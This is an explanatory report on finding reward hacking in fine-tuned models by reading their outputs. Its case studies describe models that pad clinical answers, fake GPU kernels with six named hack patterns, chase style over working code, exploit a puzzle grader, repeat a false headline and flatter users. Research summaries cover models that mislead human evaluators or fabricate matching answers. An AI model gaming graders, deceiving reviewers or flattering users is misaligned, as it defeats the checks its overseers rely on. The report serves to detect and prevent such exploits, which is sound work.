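The sign test gives the probability of a result at least this lopsided if readers had no overall preference, so that each verdict was like a coin toss. There are 2³⁰ equally likely sequences of 30 tosses, and about 2.1% of them contain 21 or more heads. The readers could have favoured either checkpoint, so the two-sided test doubles this:

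*p* = 2 × [C(30,21) + C(30,22) + … + C(30,30)] ÷ 2³⁰ = 0.043

C(30,21) is the number of ways to choose 21 of the 30 pairs. A *p* of 0.043 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so this is moderate evidence that the readers prefer step 15 on prompts like these, although the grader scores step 30 higher.

If readers prefer step 15 but step 30 earned more reward, the model hasn't necessarily learned an exploit. The readers may dislike a new style or miss correct details that the grader rewarded. The best way to find out is to look at the reasons they wrote down for the pairs where their preference and the reward disagreed. If most of those reasons mention false promises, the customer has a specific failure to count.

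The size of the preference is also uncertain. Readers chose step 15 in 70% of pairs, but the exact 95% interval runs from 51% to 85%. The test would also often miss a smaller preference. If readers would choose step 15 in 60% of all such pairs, a sample of 30 would give 21 or more wins only about 18% of the time, so a result like 17 to 13 is weak evidence that nothing changed.

The sign test leaves out ties, which can change the result in either direction:

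| Step 15 preferred | Step 30 preferred | Ties | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 9 | 0 | 0.043 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.099 |
| 17 | 7 | 6 | 0.064 |
| 21 | 5 | 4 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 0 | 24 | 0.031 |

Changing a single verdict moves *p* from 0.043 to 0.099, so treating 0.05 as a sharp line would be a mistake. The third row shows the result if six of the original verdicts (four for step 15 and two for step 30) were guesses and the readers call them ties instead. In the last row *p* is low, but the readers saw no difference in 24 of the 30 pairs, so the number of ties should always appear next to *p*.

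Repeated comparisons make a false alarm more likely. The base model and three checkpoints allow six pairwise comparisons. If none of them really differed, the chance of at least one *p* below 0.05 would be roughly one in four. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.008 here. The 21 to 9 result wouldn't pass. With 30 pairs and no ties, the customer would need at least 23 to 7 (*p* = 0.005). This is why the procedure calls for naming one main comparison in advance.

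The same test, called McNemar's test, works for features. The customer counts the prompts where only the earlier output has the feature and the prompts where only the later output has it, and ignores the rest. In Alparslan and colleagues' data, 22 prompts had gained the behaviour by step 200 and 6 had lost it, so *p* is 0.004. But step 200 had the highest rate of the 15 checkpoints they compared with the same starting model. Correcting for 15 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.003, which the result narrowly misses.

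The customer also has to fix the number of pairs in advance, because adding pairs until *p* drops below 0.05 will often produce a significant result by chance. Two readers who judge the same 30 pairs don't produce 60 independent results, and three pairs of outputs from each of ten prompts don't count as 30.

### Order, length and other biases

People may favour an answer because of its position, although the effect seems small. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), human annotators favoured the second answer by 5.1%, but stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) used data with randomised order, in which people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time. *PARIKSHA* showed judges 10% of the pairs again with the order reversed, and the human judges were over 90% consistent on average. A customer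 can repeat three of the 30 pairs in the same way, leaving the repeats out of the sign test.

The order of the answers matters more when a language model is the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second answer over 60% of the time in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. If a customer used such a judge and always put the earlier checkpoint first, order alone could produce a result like the one in the worked example.

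The evidence on how much length affects people's preferences is mixed. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length influenced people's ratings more than any other feature it measured, although the survey of their priorities did not include it. In their comments, 32% of participants praised detail and 12% praised brevity. But in the preference data examined by *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers were barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters compared with 940.

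Because these results are mixed, a fixed correction for length doesn't make sense. The customer can instead record word counts and check whether readers still prefer the same checkpoint when the paired outputs are similar in length. If the preference disappears, readers may have been reacting to length. That could still be a valid reason to prefer one output, as in the Copernicus task, which asks for a brief explanation and so makes a long one a fault.

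Other preferences vary between groups. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that people in most of the data sets it examined preferred more polite answers, but users of a general chatbot comparison site did not. Flattery can also win people over, as it did with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. The readers should therefore keep the policy open and judge answers by what a Copernicus client needs, not by which they would enjoy more.

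Comparing two answers directly may give superficial features more influence. *The Comparative Trap* (2025) found that language models favoured long and authoritative-sounding answers more strongly when comparing two answers than when scoring each separately. Human readers may not have the same bias, but judging each output alone first is an easy precaution, and it also shows whether the better output is good enough.

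Hiding the checkpoint names doesn't help much if readers can identify the checkpoint from the style. After the comparisons, but before revealing the names, the customer can ask the readers to guess which output in each pair came from the later checkpoint. If they are nearly always right, their expectations about training may have influenced their verdicts. Removing the formatting would make guessing harder, but it would also remove part of what the client will see.

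### When only the stored outputs remain

If the service has deleted the early checkpoint, as OpenAI may under its retention rule, the customer can still compare that checkpoint's saved validation answers with later ones. Both sides of the comparison should be saved answers, because a new sample from the late checkpoint might use different settings from the evaluation run, and the customer could mistake the effect of those settings for an effect of training. The customer can still hide the step numbers, randomise the order and judge the pairs before seeing the scores.

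The size of the validation set limits what a side-by-side comparison can show. With 20 prompts, as in OpenAI's sample log, readers would have to prefer one checkpoint by at least 15 to 5 for *p* to fall below 0.05.

There may also be only one saved answer per prompt, so the reader can't check whether it was typical. Neighbouring evaluation runs can partly make up for this. If the answer about encryption is honest at steps 5, 10 and 15 and false at steps 20, 25 and 30, the change is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang's averaging over consecutive checkpoints relied on a similar idea. This works less well when the behaviour is changing quickly, because neighbouring checkpoints may then really differ.

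Retraining for the same number of steps would produce a model the customer can query, but it might behave differently from the deleted one, given how much Deng and colleagues' repeated runs varied. Before substituting it, the customer should compare its answers to the validation prompts with the deleted model's saved answers.

For later jobs, the customer can avoid much of this by running the 30 comparison prompts on the base model before training and on a paused copy during training, and saving several answers to each prompt. The answers will still be available for comparison after the provider deletes the models.

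## Exploits that people found by reading

Many exploits in real training runs are cruder than the false promise about encryption. One model answered a word puzzle by putting every word in every group, and another gave every article the same headline. Of the six cases below, the first three come from OpenAI's hosted service and the last three from other kinds of training. People usually found out what the model was doing by reading its outputs, but something else, such as a jump in reward, had often made them suspicious first. Some of the published accounts don't mention what first raised suspicion.

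### Padded answers to clinical questions

In the clinical task described earlier, the model reads about a patient and has to answer with exactly one phrase. Training with the word-matching grader got nowhere, so OpenAI replaced it with a language model, GPT-4.1, and gave it a list of points to award:

| What the answer has in common with the reference | Points |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same wording | +0.15 |
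| A clinical synonym | +0.35 |
| The same disease family | +0.35 |
| Some shared terms | +0.15 |
| Nothing at all | −0.10 |

GPT-4.1 added up every line that applied, to a maximum of 1. Scores then rose by as much as 20 to 30 points because the model had started padding its answers with synonyms, doses and treatment plans. Where the reference was "aspirin", one answer gave a dose of chewable aspirin and added nitroglycerin, a different drug. Where the reference was "continue unfractionated heparin", a blood thinner, the model changed the treatment by also starting a second blood thinner, warfarin, and explained how long the two should overlap.

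The grader's instructions rewarded padding. A longer answer is more likely to include a synonym, a related condition and a shared term, which together earn 0.85, and the list has no deduction for extra words. GPT-4.1 also received only the reference and the model's answer, not the instruction to write one phrase, so it could not check whether the answer followed that instruction.

OpenAI shows both the rise in scores and the padded answers but doesn't say which it noticed first. Someone clearly read the outputs to identify the exploit, but a suspicious score curve may have prompted them to look.

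OpenAI repaired the grader by replacing the point total with six levels, from the same concept (1.00) to unrelated (0). GPT-4.1 assigned each answer a level, which made up 90% of the score. The other 10% measured how closely the answer's spelling matched the reference, and this part falls as an answer gets longer. OpenAI tested drafts of the new grading instructions on answers from the untrained model and on padded answers from the failed run. Outputs from failed runs are worth saving for this kind of test.

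With the new grader, the trained model averaged 0.72 on 100 test cases, compared with 0.67 for the untrained model. This gain is much smaller than the one from padding, and more believable. But the scores still come from the grader used in training, which OpenAI checked with another model, o3, rather than with doctors.

Some padding survived. For the reference "acute rheumatic fever", the trained model named the disease and then added the infection that causes it and the immune reaction involved. The new formula explains why this habit was hard to remove. The reference has 21 characters and the answer 99, so the spelling similarity is about 0.21. If GPT-4.1 accepts the answer as the same concept, it scores

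0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.92

The extra 78 characters cost only 0.08.

OpenAI also read a few of the trained model's imperfect answers and concluded that the new grader was marking down long ones. But the scores printed next to those answers match the old word-matching grader. The printed score for "carotid duplex ultrasound" against "carotid doppler" is 0.5525, which is exactly what the old formula gives. The new grader couldn't have produced it because it rounds to three decimal places. The padded rheumatic fever answer has a printed score of 0.85, which is what the old grader gives any inexact answer that contains every word of the reference. These scores therefore can't show how the new grader treats long answers. This mistake is easy to make when a project has had several graders, and storing the grader's version with each score would prevent it.

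### GPU kernels that skip the work

The most detailed hosted case comes from Makora, which OpenAI's staff call Mako in their talks. The company trained GPT-5 to write GPU kernels, small programs that run a calculation on a graphics chip. The model receives working code that uses PyTorch, a standard neural network library, and has to write a kernel that produces the same result faster.

Makora used Agent RFT, an extended version of the hosted service. According to *Agent Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Hang and Zhou, 2025), the model could use the customer's own tools during training, and a grader on the customer's server could score each finished rollout. OpenAI attached an identifier to every tool call and final answer so the customer could tell which ones came from the same rollout. A customer with this set-up could save training rollouts, which OpenAI's standard service doesn't show.

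Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, describe the grader. It compiles the kernel, compares its results with those of the original code, and then times it. A kernel that doesn't compile or gives wrong results gets zero. For the rest,

reward = σ(1 + speed-up − 1.8)

The speed-up is the time taken by code from PyTorch's compiler, TorchInductor, divided by the time taken by the new kernel. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

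The loophole is that a model can get the right result by calling PyTorch's existing function for the calculation instead of writing a kernel.

| Submission | Speed-up | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel that fails | – | 0 |
| Correct kernel at the untrained model's average speed | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Call to PyTorch, if it is as fast as the compiled code | 1 | 0.55 |
| Correct kernel that is twice as fast | 2 | 0.77 |

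Before training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel for 43.7% of the test problems. An honest attempt was therefore worth about 0.437 × 0.48, or 0.21, while calling PyTorch was worth about 0.55 every time. These figures are rough because the training problems were different, but the exploit was probably worth more than twice as much as an honest attempt.

Tehrani and colleagues list six versions of it:

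| Name | What the code does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the PyTorch function and nothing else |
| Identity kernel | Lets PyTorch do the work, then uses a kernel to copy the result |
| No-op kernel | Uses kernels to add zero or multiply by one |
| Unused output | Runs a kernel and ignores its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Puts the kernel in a branch of the code that never runs |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a kernel and never calls it |

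Zi and Hang say in *Fine Tuning the Enterprise* that hacking was already apparent early in training, and that the Makora team then read rollouts by hand and found seven types of hack. (The seventh may be the extra label that the paper's judge has for unfamiliar hacks.) Hang and Zhou give the same order of events. The team learned what the model was doing by reading, but the speakers don't explain in either talk what first made the team suspicious.

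A reader needs to know some programming to find these. Five of the six versions contain something that looks like a kernel, and they all give correct results, because PyTorch does the actual computation. In the paper's example of a ghost optimisation, the code uses PyTorch if a certain variable is empty and the new kernel otherwise. The variable is always empty, so the new kernel never runs, but a reader has to check where the program sets the variable to discover this.

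Makora added two filters and gave zero to any kernel that failed either. One is a program that follows names through the submitted code, without running it, to check whether they lead to at least one kernel. It should catch baseline and forgotten kernels but miss a ghost optimisation, whose kernel does appear in the code. The other filter is GPT-5, which reads the code alongside the list of known hacks. Makora also used a corrected version of its benchmark, because some of the original problems accepted trivial solutions such as filling the output with a constant.

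After training, the model wrote correct kernels for 77.0% of the 264 test problems, up from 43.7%, and the share of problems on which it beat PyTorch's compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Makora doesn't report a run without the filters, so their contribution to the gain is unknown. The amount of training data also mattered. On a smaller set of test problems, training on 100 randomly chosen examples raised the share of correct kernels from 36% to 41%, while 1,000 raised it to 58%.

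### Partial credit for a coding agent

Cosine, which makes coding agents for large companies, also trained a model through Agent RFT. The agent had 30 tools, including ones for reading files, searching code and using a terminal. At first the grader gave partial credit for attempts. Hang and Zhou report that results were poor because the model began to optimise its coding style and tone instead of producing working code.

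They don't explain how Cosine noticed the exploit. Someone may have read the code, or the test results may have stayed flat while the reward rose. This is therefore a documented exploit in a hosted service, but only weak evidence that reading finds exploits.

Cosine fixed the problem by giving no reward unless the final code passed its tests. If the code passed, a language model judged its style and tone, penalizing wordiness and emojis. The grader also rewarded agents that checked their own work, for example by running tests before reporting success.

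Suppose a grader gives 0.5 for passing the tests, 0.3 for style and 0.2 for a serious attempt. A neat program that fails the tests scores 0.5 from style and attempt, the same as an ugly program that passes them but gets no other credit. If the grader counts style and attempt only when the tests pass, the neat program scores zero.

This kind of repair would help the Copernicus customer less. If the customer multiplied the label score by the explanation score instead of averaging them, the four rollouts from the worked example would earn 1.0, 0.5, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.375. The contradictory answer has a correct label, so it would still earn 0.5. That is 0.125 above average, so training would still reinforce it, though less strongly than before.

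A strict requirement also makes learning harder because more prompts will have no successful rollout. GPT-5 could already solve some of Cosine's tasks, and Cosine used larger batches and more computing power so that each batch would contain some successes.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's general advice, since InfoQ (2025) quotes Hang as recommending continuous rewards over all-or-nothing ones. Both can be right, depending on what earns partial credit. Code that passes seven of ten tests is probably closer to working than code that passes two, but tidy code may be no closer to working than messy code.

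Zi and Hang report that the retrained model outperformed leading models on several coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench. It also no longer took more than 100 messages to finish some tasks. They give no figures for how common the exploit was before or after the repair.

### A word puzzle with no limit on group size

The next two cases come from OpenPipe, a company that makes tools for training models. Its own engineers did the training, so these are not cases of hosted fine-tuning, but the graders had the same kinds of flaws.

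*How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes an attempt to train a model on Connections, a *New York Times* puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups of four. The grader was a program that checked the model's groups against the solution. The model made no progress until around step 40, when the reward suddenly rose sharply. The engineer running the project announced that the model had solved the game.

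The jump in reward prompted the team to read the model's answers. The model was putting all 16 words in every group. Because of a bug, the program didn't check that each group contained only four words, so this answer got a perfect score. Reading a single answer was enough to explain the jump. Corbitt doesn't describe the fix or what happened afterwards.

The obvious repair is to reject any group that doesn't have exactly four words. Another is a score that counts wrong inclusions as well as omissions. Cognition, another of OpenAI's hosted customers, used one called F1 to train a model to choose which files to edit:

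F1 = 2 × correct choices ÷ (number chosen + number in the reference)

A group of all 16 words includes the four correct ones, so its F1 is 2 × 4 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.4 instead of 1. With this score, the model would still get some reward for listing everything, but more for sorting the words properly.

The puzzle's difficulty may have contributed. For *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect planted exploits in small training runs by secretly rewarding models for using an unrelated word such as "silver". The company reports that when the real task is too hard, the exploit becomes the main way for the model to earn more reward. Tasks of medium difficulty were the most resistant to the exploit, because the model could also earn reward by getting better at them. Connections is hard for language models, and Corbitt's model had apparently learned little before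 it found the bug. A reward that stays flat for a long time and then jumps is therefore more suspicious than one that climbs steadily.

### One headline for every article

Corbitt also trained a model to write titles for Hacker News, a site where people post links and vote on them. A second model, trained on existing posts and their votes, graded each title by predicting how popular it would be.

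This run went well for about 1,000 steps. Corbitt read a number of the titles during that period and thought they were getting better. Around step 1,200, the reward jumped. Corbitt looked at the outputs again and found that the model was ignoring the articles and giving every one the title "Google lays off 80% of workforce".

The grader may well have been right that people would vote for this title, but it predicted only votes, and Corbitt also needed titles to be true. *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time*, an earlier post by Corbitt, describes a model trained on 114,000 stories to predict votes from a story's title, content, web address and date. If that was the grader here, its input included the article as well as the title. But few real posts have titles completely unrelated to the article, so it would have had little chance to learn how people react to one.

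As in the puzzle case, a jump in the reward prompted the reading that found the exploit. Corbitt's earlier reading didn't find it, as expected if the titles didn't yet exploit the reward. That reading showed that the model had been improving before the jump, so a checkpoint from around step 1,000 would have been worth keeping, though OpenAI might have deleted it under its retention rule.

To fix the problem, Corbitt added a language model that checked whether the title made any claim that the article didn't support. Corbitt reports that this worked very well but gives no figures. Because the check compares each title with its own article, it would also catch a model that invents a different false headline each time, which a rule against repeated titles would miss.

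The early improvement followed by a collapse is a common pattern. *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training models from human feedback, describes how training on an imperfect reward often makes the model better at the real task at first and then worse. The exploit may also have started out very rare. Researchers at Prime Intellect found in their experiments with planted words that training could amplify patterns the untrained model almost never produced, though this took longer.

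### A collapse that resembles an exploit

Strange outputs don't always come from an exploit. Mukherjee, in *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO*, describes training a small open model to summarise Reddit posts in 20 characters. The grader looked only at length:

reward = −|20 − number of characters|

The best possible reward was 0. Less than 1% of the way through the data, the model began to fill its outputs to the length limit with random numbers. At 256 characters, each output scored −236. Every rollout for a prompt now had the same reward, so the model stopped improving.

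This is better described as a training collapse. Mukherjee calls it reward hacking, but the outputs earned a very low reward, so it isn't an exploit in the sense used here. A row of 20 full stops would have earned a perfect score, but the model didn't find that exploit.

A reader needs the scores to tell which of the two problems produced the random numbers. Nonsense with a high score means the grader needs fixing, while a low score probably means the training set-up is at fault. For the second problem, Mukherjee suggests a larger model, a shorter output limit, or a stronger penalty for drifting away from the original model, but did not test these. Mukherjee also suggests a judge that penalises incoherent text, which would help with both problems because it would also stop the grader from rewarding 20 full stops.

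### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI trained this update itself, for general conversation. The training combined several rewards instead of using a single grader, and one reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

According to OpenAI's May 2025 account of the episode, the update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and others the old one. But some expert testers who tried the model before its release reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, users complained about the flattery, and the company withdrew the update within days.

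This is the only one of the six cases in which people are known to have sensed a problem while the metrics still looked good. They had talked with the model rather than read stored outputs, but they made the same kind of judgement. OpenAI gave the metrics more weight than their warning and later acknowledged that this was wrong.

The A/B tests were not fully independent of the user feedback used in training. Users tend to like being agreed with, so flattery can earn a thumbs up during training and then do well again in a test of which version users prefer. Using the same grader for training and validation creates a similar problem, but here the shared flaw was in people's preferences.

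The testers probably lost the argument because other people couldn't check or count their feeling that something was off, while an A/B test produces a number. A note such as "praised a business plan that can't work" would have given OpenAI something to look for in other conversations. If a reader has only a vague sense that something is wrong, the next step is to find three or four outputs that produced it and write down what they have in common.

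The case suggests that a doubt shared by several experts is worth a few days' delay to investigate. It doesn't prove that testers should always have a veto, because vague misgivings are sometimes mistaken and a company that acted on all of them might never release anything. OpenAI fixed the problem by returning to the previous version, which ended the flattery but also gave up any real improvements in the update.

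### How visible the exploits were, and how late people noticed

Some of these exploits were obvious from one output, while others were visible only to a reader who had the right information or ran the code.

| Case | Visible in one output? | When people noticed | What prompted them to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical answers | Yes, with the instructions at hand | Not reported; after scores had risen by up to 20–30 points | Not reported |
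| GPU kernels | Yes, to a reader who can follow the code | Early in training | Suspected hacking; first sign not reported |
| Coding agent | Not reliably; the reader has to test the code | Not reported | Not reported |
| Word puzzle | Yes, immediately | After the jump near step 40 | Jump in reward |
| Headlines | Yes, with the article; otherwise after two or three outputs | After the jump near step 1,200 | Jump in reward |
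| GPT-4o | Sometimes; clearer over many conversations | Before release, but OpenAI acted only afterwards | Testers' impressions |

In the headline case, whether a reader spots the exploit depends on what they have open. "Google lays off 80% of workforce" is a plausible title on its own, but it is plainly wrong next to an article about databases. The same title on two different articles would make anyone suspicious, and a reader would notice the repetition at once in a spreadsheet of titles. Someone judging one title at a time, without the articles, might rate them all highly.

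OpenPipe doesn't report what either run cost, and the step numbers are a poor guide. The share of work lost is a better measure. The puzzle model had apparently learned nothing useful by step 40, so the whole run was wasted. The headline model had trained well for about 1,000 steps, and a saved checkpoint could have preserved most of that work. OpenAI needed a new grader and a new training run for the clinical task, which is why it recommends starting with a small run to look for reward hacking before paying for a large one. The GPT-4o mistake was the most serious, because the flattery had reached the public by the time OpenAI acted.

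In both OpenPipe cases, the reward jumped because the exploit had spread to a large share of the outputs, so reading two or three was enough to find it. Finding it earlier would have taken much more reading. If the Google headline had appeared in 1% of outputs at step 1,000, Corbitt would have needed to read about 300 titles for a 95% chance of seeing it. A reader can use a jump in the reward as a cue to check outputs, but the jump often comes after the exploit has spread widely.

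These cases can't show how often readers find exploits, because people can only publish the ones that somebody found. Prime Intellect makes a similar point about the wider research, much of which starts with someone noticing odd behaviour in a finished model and working backwards to the flaw in the reward. Exploits that are easy to see and funny once explained are probably overrepresented.

The coding agent and GPT-4o are the most worrying of the six because their exploits improved the qualities that a casual reader notices first. The code was neater and the conversation warmer, so someone comparing an early checkpoint with a late one might well have preferred the late one.

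## What readers miss

An attractive exploit is only one of four reasons why reading can fail, and the Copernicus job could suffer from all of them:

- The exploit looks like good work. "Yes, Copernicus encrypts data in transit and at rest" is more reassuring than the honest answer, so a hurried reader may prefer it.
- The evidence isn't in the answer. A model that has learned to write "needs review" for any unusual question will sometimes be right, and only its reasoning would show that it was guessing.
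- The exploit appears only on prompts nobody sampled. The model may invent details about subcontractors, but none of the 20 validation questions mentions subcontractors.
- The reader doesn't know enough. Someone who can't tell encryption in transit from encryption at rest won't notice that the policy covers only one of them.

Reading more outputs in the same way does little to catch any of these, because either the exploit almost never appears in the outputs the reader sees or the reader almost never notices it when it does.

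### Readers who accepted wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes what readers accept. In RLHF, the reward comes from people's ratings or from something built to imitate them. People judged a model's outputs from before and after this training, on two tasks with known right answers.

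In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers. The model chose one and argued for it. The readers were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had the passage and three minutes per question. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for an algorithm problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average. The readers were ten computer science or electronic engineering students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own test cases.

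Each task had 250 questions. Readers didn't know which version of the model had written an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers trained the reading model twice, with different rewards, so there are three sets of results:

| | Reading, reward imitates judges of such arguments | Reading, reward imitates chatbot users' preferences | Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests |
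|---|---|---|---|
| Change in readers' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Change in correctness | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| Readers' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that readers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. Subtracting its values from 100% gives the readers' sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs they caught. The students caught 70% of the wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. In the first reading run, sensitivity fell from 59% to 35%, and readers did worse overall than random guessing.

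The students put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's wrong programs often passed all three to five tests that a student wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to follow. In one pair, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's only 26.8%, yet the student found the fault in the untrained model's program because it was in a short, clearly separated function. In the reading task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and stopped arguing for both answers at once.

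Wen and colleagues also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Those models improved at the tasks and misled readers far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the flawed reward caused the other models to mislead readers.

### Doubts about the study

The reading results need extra caution. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for much of the effect. The training program cut the passages so short that, in GPT-4o's judgment, about 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound convincing without being able to learn to answer correctly.

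When the critics supplied the full passages for one of the two reading runs, accuracy rose to over 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. But they had also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering. When they made those two changes and kept the shortened passages, accuracy stayed near chance but the reward hacking still disappeared, so the shortening can't be the whole explanation. They didn't repeat the human readings. In the programming task they found milder flaws, such as about a third of the problem descriptions being cut short, and doubted that these explained most of the effect.

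The original researchers replied that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that a grader without the passage stands in for a person who has no time to check it. That is a fair description of some graders but a poor one of ordinary RLHF, and the paper didn't mention either condition. The reading results are therefore weak evidence about what careful training does, but they are still decent evidence about readers, because people who had the passage open accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers.

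A customer of a hosted service could recreate the faulty set-up with a single omission. The Copernicus model never sees the policy either, but its grader does. Leaving the policy out of the grader's instructions would recreate both conditions that the critics found.

### From human approval to a customer's grader

RFT rewards come from a grader rather than from people's approval, so it isn't obvious that RFT would teach a model to mislead people. A word-matching program, for example, doesn't reward answers for pleasing a reader. A model trained against one may list four diagnoses, but that wouldn't fool a reader who has the instructions open.

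The risk depends on how much the grader's blind spots overlap with the reader's. If both miss the same faults, a model that learns to get past the grader also gets past the reader, even though it isn't rewarded for that. The programming task is direct evidence of this, because its reward was a short piece of code. In a pilot, students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with this reward, nearly as high as the 0.63 between two students' verdicts, but only 0.49 with true correctness.

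They chose that reward because it resembled the readers, so the result shows what can happen with a coded grader, not how often it happens. But customers may create the same overlap by accident. Suppose someone reads fifty outputs, notes what they check, and turns those checks into a grader. If they then read the trained model's outputs with the same checks in mind, they will probably approve of whatever the grader scored highly. To catch more errors, they need checks that the grader lacks, such as running a program on an input that nobody used in training, or searching the policy for each claim in an explanation.

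Language-model graders probably share more of readers' mistakes than word-matching graders do, since a confident argument can mislead both. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its solutions. Reward kept rising while the judge got steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on unseen problems peaked at about 73% and then fell. Microsoft's suggested warning sign, a wide gap between training and validation reward, would have been little help, because the gap was smaller with this judge than in a run that checked answers against the correct ones.

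Nobody tested whether those solutions would also have fooled people, and the judge had no reference answer, though most hosted graders do. A reference answer helps check only the part of the output that the grader compares with it. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), models learned to label content according to a written policy. Under training pressure, they wrote plausible, well-organised explanations for the correct label, even when nothing in the policy or its meaning supported those explanations. This task is very close to the Copernicus task, and a reader who trusts the label will be inclined to trust the explanation.

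A reward can also train a model to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), small models earned reward for changing the beliefs of a simulated listener. With stubborn listeners, the number of made-up claims on one test set rose from about one per conversation to more than six within 100 steps. A customer's grader also rewards persuasion if it predicts whether a client will be satisfied or a sale will close. Because the listeners were models, the experiment measures how much the speakers invented, not how many people would have believed them.

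### How many errors experts catch

The freelancers and students weren't experts in what they judged, and they had little time. Experts do better on some tasks, but in recent measurements they did worse than most people would guess.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. Some of the assessments contained planted errors, and the experts caught 44% of them. They also wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 51% of the errors in which the system reported something that wasn't there, but only 40% of those in which it overlooked something that was there. Readers of rollouts should expect the same difficulty, because nothing in the text shows where a warning is missing.

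Doctors reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients did slightly worse. They missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts on average in a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

Both studies used ordinary mistakes, not exploits that training had selected for getting past a grader. Exploits may be harder to spot if they look like good work, or easier if they are crude. Still, for subtle faults, it is more realistic to plan on readers catching half than 80%. A reader who catches 44% needs to read 135 outputs for a 95% chance of noticing an exploit that occurs in 5% of them, compared with 59 for a reader who catches every instance.

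Readers miss more when they see a verdict first. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms next to suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. A grader's score is also a machine's verdict that is usually right, so the experiment is good evidence for the earlier advice to hide the score, although nobody has repeated it with graders.

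Training people to use AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Some could consult ChatGPT advice with serious errors inserted, and they scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who got the advice without errors.

### Evidence outside the answer

Some exploits can't be detected from the answer alone because the answer is correct. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined AI agents on 97 tasks and looked for runs that reached an answer without doing the work. In most of the runs it found, the agent had fabricated a value that matched the reference but appeared in nothing the agent had read and in no output of any program it had run. The rate was about one run in eight for two Claude models and about one in two for a model listed as GPT-Sol. People checked all 63 cases attributed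 to GPT-Sol and one of the Claude models against the full record and confirmed every one.

A reader or grader who only compares the final answer with the reference would approve all of these runs. Only someone who checks the answer against what the tools returned will catch them, so the service has to keep the tool calls and their results. A shortcut may also depend on something the record doesn't show, such as an answer file left in a folder. The customer should look through the environment before the job starts, including any files the model could open but isn't supposed to need.

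The model's reasoning may also contain evidence, but OpenAI's customers could get only a summary of it. A summary might read "considered the encryption policy and decided that a review was needed" whether the full text shows the model considering the policy or contains a line such as "unusual question, so needs review is the safe label". Customers also can't rely on searching the summary for suspicious phrases, because the summariser may have removed them. If the summary doesn't mention the grader, the customer can't tell whether the model never reasoned about it or the summariser left it out.

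In OpenAI's sample log, the model used an average of 3,330 reasoning tokens on training prompts and 1,949 on validation prompts at the same step. The validation prompts may have been easier, since they also earned higher rewards. Or the model may have been working through a shortcut that raised rewards only on the training prompts. Reading a few pages of the reasoning would probably show which explanation is right, but the customer gets the average token counts, not the reasoning itself.

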